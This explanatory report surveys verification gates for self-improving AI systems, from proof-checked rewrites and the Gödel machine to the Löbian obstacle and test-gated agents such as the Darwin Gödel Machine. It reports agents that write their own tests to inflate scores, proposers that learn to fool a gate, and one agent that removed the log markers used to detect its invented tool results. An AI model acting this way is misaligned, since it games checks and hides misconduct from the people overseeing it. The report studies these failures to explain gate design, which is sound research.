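# What verification-gated self-improvement costs in capability and competitiveness

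## How a verification gate works and what it can cost

Self-improving software changes its own code, or the code of other programs it maintains, without a person writing each change. Theorists have discussed such systems for decades, and AI models that write code have since made building them ordinary engineering. Agents now patch programs, revise their own prompts and tools, and propose replacements for whole components. Some of these changes do damage, so the people who run such systems usually add a verification gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect.

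Gates differ in the evidence they require. A test gate accepts a change that does well enough on tests or benchmarks. A statistical gate accepts one when the evidence keeps the chance of error below a set limit. A proof gate, the strictest, requires a machine-checked mathematical proof that the changed program meets a precise written requirement. A proof gate protects the developer against one class of mistakes, but it rejects some improvements, reduces speed, and takes labour and time.

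### The loop

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of the process. While a program *p* runs, a proposer, which may be a language model, a search algorithm or *p* itself, produces a candidate *q*. The gate takes both programs as input and must return "apply" or "drop" in finite time. If it returns "apply", *q* replaces *p* and becomes the baseline for the next round. Otherwise *p* keeps running and the proposer tries again.

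Whether *q* is actually better than *p* depends on a true score, *J*, which Moser and colleagues assign to each program and which may be impossible to compute. A gate is sound if it applies *q* only when *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*), and complete if it applies every *q* for which that holds. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Having both is hard, and for programs in general a family of impossibility theorems rules it out. A missed improvement is a good change that the gate rejects.

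*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a small working loop. Its gate adopts a change only if verified correctness strictly improves, and never on the basis of a stale test set alone. The loop raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a planted candidate that only inflated the model's confidence. The developers also checked the gate's decision rule on all 72 combinations of inputs that can reach it, which comes close to proving the rule, though the accuracy gain is still only a measurement.

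A gate's reliability depends on who controls it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) covers agents that edit a program and its tests together. These agents can raise their test results without improving the program users get, because the new tests may share the new program's mistaken assumptions.

### Specification, proof and checker

Suppose a system is looking for a faster version of a routine it maintains. The routine takes two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns them as *x* and *y*, smaller first. Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, so somebody has to write the specification first.

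The requirement *x* ≤ *y* is obvious but too weak on its own. As teaching material from the University of Maryland on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows, a program that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 and 42 satisfies it. That program is also very fast, so a system optimizing for speed might well propose it. The course then adds two clauses that rule it out: *x* must equal *a* or *b*, and so must *y*. But a program that returns *a* twice still meets all three clauses, and given 5 and 3 it returns 5 and 5. One more clause, *x* + *y* = *a* + *b*, rules out that program too.

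With the specification in place, the system proposes replacing the comparison with arithmetic:

*x* = (*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|) / 2 and *y* = (*a* + *b* + |*a* − *b*|) / 2

A test gate would run this program on sample pairs. If every sample listed the smaller number first, it would also pass a program that returns its inputs unchanged. A proof gate requires a proof that covers all pairs. If *a* ≤ *b*, then |*a* − *b*| is *b* − *a*, and the formulas reduce to *x* = *a* and *y* = *b*. If *a* > *b*, they reduce to *x* = *b* and *y* = *a*. All four clauses hold in both cases, so the gate applies the change. If the proposer had offered the same formulas without a proof, the gate would have rejected a correct program.

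Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems write formal proofs, exploit this difference. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that Lean turns whatever the user or an automated tool has written into an explicit proof object, which a small program called the kernel then checks. Errors in the search tools cannot make a false theorem pass. This makes proof gates attractive for AI-written code, because the AI does not have to be trusted. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the word "vericoding" for this division of labour: a person writes the specification, an AI writes both program and proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof.

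Some things must still be trusted, and these are called the trusted base. Lean's reference manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, for which it offers a tool that rebuilds the proof in a sandbox and compares the theorem with a trusted copy. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, the comparison tool and the sandbox, and must trust that the theorem means what its reader thinks it means. Running the verified program adds the compiler and the runtime system to the trusted base. For example, the argument above for the sorting routine treats whole numbers as unlimited in size, but on hardware with 64-bit integers *a* + *b* can overflow, and then the proved routine returns wrong results.

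Verifiers also limit how many proofs must be redone after each change. When Dafny checks one routine, it ignores the bodies of all the others and relies only on their specifications (*Software Specification*, Instituto Superior Técnico). Changing the body of the sorting routine therefore requires one new proof, and the proofs of the routines that call it remain valid. Changing its specification may also require new proofs for any callers that relied on the old one.

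### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the original design for a proof-gated system that rewrites itself. The program has two parts running side by side. One works on the machine's task, while the other searches for a rewrite of the program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The rewrite may change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

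The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability and arithmetic, the machine's own initial code, and its goal. The goal is a utility function *u*, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. To rewrite itself at a time *t*, the machine must prove a target theorem:

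*u*(switch to the rewrite at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*)

Most of the difficulty is on the right-hand side. If the machine does not switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting for any rewrite the search could still find. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows directly. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine executes is the best available choice according to its own axioms and utility function. The time spent on proof search also counts against *u*.

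Some target theorems are easy to prove. Doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the moment it takes, and the machine can prove this without calculating either utility exactly. But it must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, or cannot prove in time if its resources are limited. Schmidhuber replies that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This is only partly convincing, because engineers adopt changes on test evidence every day. A later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, drops the proof requirement for that reason. But Schmidhuber's machine is not confined to certainties about the world, since it can reason about probabilities and use its observations as premises.

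Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementation existed yet and that one would probably need a thoughtful choice of axioms and proof searcher. The searcher in the 2003 design tries proof-generating programs and gives each a share of time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. In a language of 50 instructions, a useful program ten instructions long would get about one part in 10<sup>17</sup> of the time. The design allows a better searcher, and AI provers are far better. The axioms are harder to replace. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) aligns its self-improvement scheme with the Gödel machine, but the axiom system and the utility function must still be supplied from outside.

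*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013) is a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview with a researcher who was building a Gödel machine. Steunebrink had solved how to let a program inspect itself at almost any moment, with about 50 million opportunities a second on a desktop computer. It was still unclear how well theorem provers would work on running code that includes the prover itself.

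Self-reference causes a deeper problem. Before a Gödel machine switches to another Gödel machine with the same proof system, it needs assurance that whatever its successor proves will be true. That requires proving its own system consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent system of this strength can do so. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that the machine also has trouble evaluating the option of not switching. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so it might happen to prove the theorem needed to approve the best possible action. The machine cannot rule out that its unchanged self is such a system, so it cannot prove that any rewrite does strictly better. One workaround gives each successor a weaker proof system, but this limits the number of rewrites, to seven in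 their example. Fallenstein and Soares found a way to allow endless rewrites for a simplified agent, but had difficulty extending it to the Gödel machine.

These problems matter most when the gate has to approve changes to itself. A system avoids them if it rewrites its other code and leaves a small external checker unchanged, which is how practical proof gates work.

### Where the costs fall

The most direct drawback of a verification gate is missed improvements. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a gate by the share of unsafe changes it accepts and the share of safe changes it accepts. A sound verifier accepts no unsafe changes, but it can also reject a large share of safe ones. In a trial on GPT-2, a small language model, Scrivens's verifier accepted about 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, provided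 that its estimates of the model's sensitivity to changes were right.

Programs that pass the gate may also run slower, because developers may choose plainer code that is easier to prove. The gate may have no way to accept some kinds of program at all, however capable the proposer becomes. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) studies an agent that repairs small logical programs. Over 36,864 paired runs, showing the agent why its attempts had failed reduced the number of calls to the verifier but did not widen the range of tasks the agent could complete. Changing what the gate permitted did widen that range.

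Writing specifications and proofs also takes labour. A conference talk (AI Engineer, 2026) describes a project in which AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean in about a week. The main requirement, that decompressing compressed data returns the original data, fits on one line. The proof runs to 32,000 lines and covers inputs smaller than 1 GiB. The requirement does not ensure that the data gets smaller, so a "compressor" that leaves data unchanged would meet it.

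Checking takes time too, and proposals now arrive quickly. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, points to a 100,000-line C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, and that no one formally verified. Holding it back until someone proved it correct would have delayed it for an unknown time. But Schmidhuber argued for proof partly because it saves time. A machine that learns throughout its life could test only one long-term strategy by following it, whereas a proof might show in advance whether a strategy is worth adopting.

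Some of these costs are one-off and stay fixed, such as code that runs 10% slower, while others compound by lowering the rate of improvement, so the gap widens with every round. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ungated system improves by 5% a round and a gated rival by 4%. The rival is 10% behind after 11 rounds and 38% behind after 50. Missed improvements and delay compound whenever later changes build on earlier ones. Slow code is usually a one-off cost, but it compounds if the slow program is the one that searches for the next improvement, because each round then takes longer. Bad changes that slip through a looser gate can also compound, since later work builds on them.

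### The price of a mistake

For a single batch of proposals, the value of a gate is

(good changes accepted × gain) − (bad changes accepted × loss) − cost of checking

In a hypothetical batch of 100 proposed changes, 20 are good and worth +1 each, and 80 are bad. The proof gate accepts few of the good changes and none of the bad ones, and its checks take a lot of resources. The test gate takes few resources and accepts nearly all the good changes, but also a tenth of the bad ones.

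| | Proof gate | Test gate |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| Bad changes accepted (of 80) | 0 | 8 |
| Cost of checking | 2 | 0.5 |
| Net value if each bad change loses 1 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Net value if each bad change loses 3 | 6 | −6.5 |

Which gate is better depends on how much a bad change loses. The test gate nets more than the proof gate when each bad change loses less than about 1.44, but above about 2.19 it is worse than making no changes at all. With no gate, the batch would lose 60 even if each bad change lost only 1. The proof gate accepts no bad changes, so its result depends instead on how many good ones it can prove. If better provers raised that number from 8 to 12 with the same overhead, the proof gate would net 10 and beat the test gate even when each bad change loses only 1.

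## Why a sound gate must reject some real improvements

Better provers would let a proof gate accept more of the good changes it checks, but no prover will let it accept all of them. This limit comes from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute, and applies to every automatic gate that always gives an answer and never accepts a bad change. A separate limit from logic applies to changes that replace the gate itself.

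### A candidate that runs its own gate

Moser and colleagues prove their main result with a simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. A candidate *q* therefore improves on the current program *p* only if *q* scores 1 and *p* scores 0. The gate *V* is a program that always halts.

Suppose *V* is sound and complete, so it accepts every improvement and nothing else. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0. Let *q* be a program that, on input 0, runs *V* on the pair (*p*, *q*), then outputs 0 if *V* accepts and 1 if *V* rejects.

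If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and scores no better than *p*, so *V* is not sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so *V* is not complete. So no gate can be both sound and complete.

*q* can run the gate on its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory: for any computable way of rewriting programs, some program computes the same function before and after the rewrite. A simple case is the quine, a program that prints its own source text. Moser and colleagues also provide a Lean version of the proof.

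The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as two programs can score differently. The candidate then behaves like the lower-scoring program if the gate accepts it and like the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it. Success rate on a benchmark is such a score, but running speed is not, since two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds. Still, a faster program is an improvement only if its outputs are right, which does depend only on what it computes.

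For a gate that judges single candidates, this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953), as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. The newer proof also shows how to build a candidate that defeats a particular gate. A proposer that can query the gate or see enough of its verdicts can learn to predict them and use the predictions in a similar way. In practice, its task is easier than *q*'s, because it only needs to find bad changes that the gate accepts.

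### Searching, flipping coins and hiding the gate

One good change per round would be enough for a self-improving system, so it does not need a correct verdict on every candidate. Moser and colleagues therefore also consider a searcher, which receives *p* and the code of the proposal generator. The searcher must return an improvement if the generator offers one, and may otherwise report that it found nothing.

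This is impossible too. Their generator's first proposal is a program *q* that runs the searcher on *p* and the generator's own code, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns *q* and 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is *p*. If the searcher returns *q*, then *q* scores 0. If it returns *p*, it has found no improvement. If it reports nothing, it has missed *q*, which in that case scores 1.

Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict on any given pair of programs with probability at most 1/3. The gate always halts, so each pair has only finitely many possible sequences of coin flips. A deterministic program could simulate them all, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which cannot exist. This result covers only gates that must be reliable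 on every pair, so it does not rule out a gate that is usually right about the candidates it actually receives, which is the goal of statistical gates.

Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from building *q* directly, but *q* still exists, and another proposer could find something similar. A gate that remembers earlier queries has the same weakness, though *q* may differ for each state of its memory. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program that always halts. They therefore don't rule out a role for human judgement, but this exception gives no reason to think that a reviewer can determine whether a program ever halts.

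### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

The guarantees hold again if the searcher works within fixed limits. It considers at most *B* candidates, allows a set number of steps for generating each one, and runs each for at most *T* steps. A program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. The searcher tests the candidates in turn and returns the first that beats *p* on this bounded score. It always halts, never returns a program that fails to beat *p*, and finds an improvement whenever there is one among the candidates generated within these limits.

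The self-referential candidate no longer works because it has to run the whole searcher inside itself. The searcher needs more than *T* steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can grow with the program under review, provided the searcher can compute them before it starts.

Such a guarantee may still require too much computation to be practical. Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, and they evaluate each agent by working through every possible history. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, one candidate could require checking 10<sup>20</sup> histories.

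A time limit also creates a failure that needs no self-reference and no hostile proposer. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Updates so far | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
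| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one slow correct answer and breaks another. The bounded score still rises, because the broken answer was already too slow to count. By the end, the system has lost half its ability, even though every update passed a gate that is sound and complete for that score.

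How much this matters depends on why the limit exists. If users need an answer within *T* steps, the slow answers were worthless and the updates are real improvements. If developers set the limit only to save computing time, users have lost something. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically re-evaluating with a larger budget, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the schedule of checks.

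### How much a sound gate misses

A proof gate misses infinitely many improvements, as Moser and colleagues show for their own score. Sorting gives a more familiar example. For any unrelated program *m*, a correct sorting routine has a variant that first runs *m* for as many steps as the list has items. If *m* halts within those steps, the variant returns an empty list. Otherwise, it sorts the list. The variant is therefore correct on all lists exactly when *m* never halts.

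No sound proof gate can accept every correct variant, whatever proofs it is given. If one could, a program could search through all possible proofs to find every *m* that never halts, and run each *m* to find those that do. This would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. The gate must also miss infinitely many correct variants, because if it missed only finitely many, its designers could add them as a list of exceptions and it would then accept every correct variant.

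But no developer would want these variants, because they do the same work as the original routine more slowly and are harder to prove correct. The theorems establish that missed improvements exist, but not how often a real proposer would produce one or how valuable it would be. In Scrivens's trial, a verifier accepted about 35% of safe changes to a small language model. This is better evidence of the size of the loss, although it covers only one verifier and one model.

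Useful programs can lack proofs too. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. Its correctness on every input depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved, so a proof gate would have rejected it. No comparably general test had a complete proof until 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena produced one. This is a more ordinary kind of missed improvement, where nobody has found the proof yet. The loss still depends on the specification. By 1980 Michael Rabin had a randomised version of Miller's test with a proven bound on its error, and a gate whose specification tolerated a tiny chance of error could have accepted it.

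### Programs that come with proofs

The contrived sorting routines suggest a reply to the impossibility theorems. The proposer can submit only programs it knows how to prove correct, each with its proof, so the gate does not have to judge arbitrary programs. Type checkers already work like this. They cannot decide exactly which programs would run without type errors, so they accept only programs that follow rules which exclude such errors, and programmers learn to write within those rules.

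This reply is good, and most practical proof gates rely on it, but it has a drawback that is easiest to see in languages whose programs all provably halt. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a working example. Milawa is a proof assistant whose logic doubles as a programming language. Before it accepts a recursive function, the user must supply a measure, such as the length of a list, and prove that the measure shrinks with every recursive call. Without this rule, a user could define *f*(*x*) = 1 + *f*(*x*), which contradicts Milawa's theorem that no *a* equals 1 + *a*.

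No language of this kind can express every function that some always-halting program computes. If a checker can recognise the language's programs, then another program can list them as *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, *p*<sub>3</sub> and so on. Considering only programs that take a number and return a number, define

*d*(*n*) = *p*<sub>*n*</sub>(*n*) + 1

An ordinary program can compute *d*, and it always halts because every *p*<sub>*n*</sub> does. But *d* is not in the list, because if it were program number *k*, then *d*(*k*) would equal *d*(*k*) + 1. The language also cannot express its own interpreter, because a programmer could turn that interpreter into *d*. A self-improving system confined to such a language could not write a full replacement for the software that runs it.

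In practice this loss of expressive power is small. A reasonably rich language of this kind can still run any ordinary program for a fixed number of steps, which can be astronomically large. It cannot compute functions that need more steps than any limit it can express, but those would take too long to run to be of practical use.

Program length is a more serious problem. Manuel Blum's size theorem (1967) shows that restricting a language can make programs longer by more than any computable factor. For any computable function *f*, such as *f*(*k*) = 2<sup>*k*</sup>, some programs in the restricted language have ordinary equivalents so short that *f* of the ordinary program's length is still less than the restricted program's length. For languages whose programs all halt, a short argument gives a stronger result about the shortest restricted program for a task.

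For any large number *k*, an ordinary program can list every restricted program of length up to *f*(*k*), run them all on the input *n*, and return the largest output plus 1. It always halts, and its output differs from that of every program on its list. A restricted program can compute the same function by including copies of all the listed programs and returning their largest output plus 1, but it must be longer than *f*(*k*), or it would be on the list. The ordinary program consists of fixed code and the number *k*, so for large *k* it is shorter than *k* characters. With *f*(*k*) = 2<sup>*k*</sup>, this program of fewer than *k* characters has only restricted equivalents longer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> characters.

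If a gate instead accepts ordinary programs accompanied by proofs that they halt, the extra length can go into the proof. The same argument, applied to each program and its proof as a single object, shows that the program can stay short but its proof has to be enormous. This is better for the user, who runs the program many times and may check the proof only once, but a proposer has to find that proof and the gate has to read it. Like the impossibility theorems, the size theorem shows only that extreme cases exist and gives no estimate for ordinary software.

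### Approving a successor

So far the gate has stayed in place while other code changed. A system that is also allowed to replace the gate has the same problem as the Gödel machine, which is how to trust whatever a successor will prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The obstacle is named after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

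Let *T* be a formal theory strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ stand for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who trusts *T* believes this for every φ. But *T* can prove the formula only for each φ that it can already prove.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose *T* proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to *T* as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove φ. If *T* does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" cannot cause a contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a theory of this strength can do that only if it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to *T* leads to a contradiction, *T* proves φ.

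Fallenstein and Soares apply this to a self-modifying agent that has a default action and an untrusted component that may suggest an alternative. The agent takes the alternative only if the component also supplies a valid *T*-proof that the alternative is at least as good as the default. The agent then considers a successor of the same design, whose default is known to be acceptable. The obvious argument for the successor is that it will do at least as well as its default, because it will either take that default or act on a *T*-proof that something else is at least as good, and whatever *T* proves is true.

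The agent cannot carry out this argument within *T*, because *T* cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Adding the missing step to *T* would make things worse. Suppose *T* proved, for every action, that if *T* proves the action is at least as good as the default, then it is. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and the agent could justify even the worst one available.

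The danger does not depend on the details of formal logic. Suppose an agent's only goal is for a button to be pressed eventually, no matter by whom or what, and it can either press the button now or leave everything unchanged. It might reason that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a sound argument that waiting longer is fine. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting now is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory presses the button, because the same obstacle that stops it from approving good successors also stops it from completing the argument for waiting.

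Fallenstein and Soares partly avoid the obstacle with an infinite sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is right about a limited class of claims. These are claims that a checkable condition holds at every future step, for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by that step. An agent can move along this sequence indefinitely.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, argues that the obstacle disappears if the agent is allowed to hold beliefs outside its logic. An agent that acts on its own proofs must already believe that its logic is sound, so it can trust any proof in that logic, whatever the source. People use proof assistants this way. But a gate that requires a *T*-proof for each change cannot accept a change based on a belief outside *T*. Its designers could add a rule to trust any successor that uses *T*, but they would need to restrict how the agent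 uses that trust, or it could justify endless procrastination.

Another proposal is to replace proof with probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties when they create successors. Avoiding Löb's theorem does not solve every problem, however. According to Fallenstein and Soares, an earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as the proof-based ones.

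### How Milawa replaces its own checker

Milawa replaces its own proof checker several times without meeting the obstacle. According to Kookamara's web page *Milawa*, people verify a first checker, A, by reading it. A then checks a proof that a more powerful checker, B, is sound, B does the same for C, and so on. In the finished system, the chain runs from the original kernel through provers numbered Level 2 to Level 11, each accepting larger proof steps than the one before.

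The method works because Milawa requires a proof, for each new checker, that any formula it accepts also has a proof the old checker would accept. This proof only compares two ways of proving things. It doesn't have to show that the formulas are true or that *T* is right, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it. If A is trustworthy, then so is every later checker.

Trust in A has to come from somewhere else. Jared Davis's thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, relied on ordinary human review of a very simple program. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used HOL4, a separate proof assistant, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the 1,700 lines of its kernel implement that logic correctly. The proof extends down to the machine code that runs the kernel. Milawa did not prove its own soundness, and could not have if its logic is consistent.

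The project took a lot of work, even though it involved no new theory. Myreen and Davis (2011) report in *A Verified Runtime for a Verified Theorem Prover* that the first checker is 800 lines long and the full prover is 100,000. Approving the full prover took 13,000 theorems, whose proofs fill 8 GB. The later checkers accept much larger steps, so users can write shorter proofs, but those checkers cannot prove any theorem that the first checker could not prove in principle.

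### Keeping the checker fixed

A simpler option is to keep the checker unchanged. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. Before it installs an update, it requires a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement. It also compares the update's replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, with its own, and rejects the update if that code has changed.

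The designers establish once, from outside the system, that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of those proofs are true, so no update needs a proof that the checker is trustworthy. The first version is safe until it installs an update, and it installs only an update that is safe until the next update. The replacement mechanism never changes, so the same reasoning covers every later version.

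Letting updates change the mechanism requires stronger assumptions each time. Fallenstein and Kumar work in higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of several proof assistants. They built a tool that derives "if HOL proves φ, then φ" for a wide range of statements, on the assumption that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that standard set theory cannot prove one exists. Trusting proofs that already assume one such cardinal requires assuming a second, larger one, and so on.

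Fallenstein and Kumar allow any number of updates by counting down the updates that remain. A version is safe for *t* updates if it and every version it leads to behave safely for *t* further replacements. A proof that the current version is safe for *t* + 1 updates may assume *t* + 1 nested cardinals, while the proof for its successor covers *t* updates and may assume only *t* cardinals. Both numbers drop by one with each update, so the same argument works at every step. Covering all values of *t* requires a still stronger assumption, such as the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists use fairly often but cannot derive from the standard axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the logical machinery in HOL4 and left its use in an actual self-modifying system to future work.

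A fixed checker blocks few improvements in most software maintenance, because proofs about compilers, file systems or sorting routines rarely need more logical strength than a modern proof assistant offers. But it rules out several kinds of change. A literal comparison of code rejects a faster checker even if the new one accepts the same proofs, so the system would need something like Milawa's method to adopt it. If the checker has a bug, people must repair it from outside the loop. The system also could not move to a design with no separate checker to compare, such as one spread over many computers where no single part decides on changes.

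The gate also cannot adopt a theory stronger than *T*, so it will keep rejecting any improvement that is provable only with axioms beyond *T*, however good the proposer becomes. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) relaxes this restriction by adding levels. It describes a tower of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which a program can modify the interpreter that runs it if the modification carries a proof. The rules for accepting a modification can change too, but only through the gate one level up. In one demonstration, the system changed its own language so that applying a number to other numbers multiplies them all, so (2 3 4) now gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result, because no proof could show that existing programs would still behave as before.

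In Amin's demonstration, Lean's kernel checks the proofs and does not change. A related program, *climber*, accepts new axioms for its theory, each with a soundness certificate that Lean checks. The theory can grow as long as the proposer finds suitable axioms, but it can never gain an axiom whose soundness Lean cannot prove.

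## Gates that accept test results or statistics instead of proofs

Most self-improving agents built so far don't use proofs. Their gates rely on benchmark scores, statistical tests or simple checks that the new code still runs.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof requirement because in practice nobody can prove that a typical change to an AI agent will be beneficial overall. The paper gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which may help the agent in one setup and confuse it in another, depending on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. The system therefore tries each change and measures the result.

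The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent rewrites only the program, not the model. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.

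The archive keeps every copy that compiles and can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, up from 20% at the start. Two of the changes that led to this agent had lowered the score. A gate that required every change to raise the score would have rejected both and ended the lineage that produced the best agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a score of 39.7% for a greedy version of the system, which builds only on the best agent so far. Any strict gate, not just one that requires proofs, can therefore reject a change whose value appears only later.

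Zhang and colleagues found that their best agent scored 38% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, against 14% for the original agent. On the full benchmark it scored 30.7%, against 14.2%, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. This is normal when picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the winner is often partly lucky. In a side experiment on agents that invent the results of tools they never ran, one agent raised its score by removing the log markers used to detect the invented results. A single run of the system on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

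### What later systems reached

Later systems still use test results, but differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, which protects agents that score poorly but make good starting points. The original system used a fixed procedure to maintain the archive and pick parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces its modifications.

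Scores have risen a lot. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 78.3% for the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). But these systems use different language models, so the figures do not show which method is better.

Ren, Rong and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026), using the same starting agent and language model for every system. They also tested their own system, ELITE, which uses no benchmark results while it improves itself. In each round, ELITE writes seven separate changes, reads the resulting code and combines the compatible ideas into one new version. It accepts this version if the code passes fixed checks, such as whether it compiles and whether its tools respond correctly.

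| System | Evidence used to choose changes | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark results | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Benchmark results | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 16 |
| ELITE | Code inspection and fixed checks | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 5 |
| ELITE without the checks | Code inspection only | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% | – |

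The two Gödel machines chose their changes using the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks that produced their final Pro scores. They improved greatly on those tasks and hardly at all on the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found much better transfer in 2025, when an agent developed on SWE-bench doubled its score on Polyglot. Their agent used a weaker language model, so a better editing tool may have helped it on almost any task. But ELITE's gains on the other two benchmarks show that general improvements were still possible in 2026, and that the Gödel machines missed them by selecting on benchmark score. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to keep whichever of its seven candidates scored best on 30 Pro tasks, it reached 91.7% on Pro but lost ground on the other benchmarks, though they ran this version only once.

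The bottom row of the table shows that without its very simple checks, ELITE ended up worse than the agent it started from. However, the checks don't measure whether working code is an improvement, and in one run the score fell twice even though every accepted version had passed them.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Benchmarks are outside the agent's control, but many agents also write their own tests. *Self-Authored Verification* (July 2026) measured how misleading these tests can be. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. The final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests in all 35 cases, but played worse than random button presses in 15 of them.

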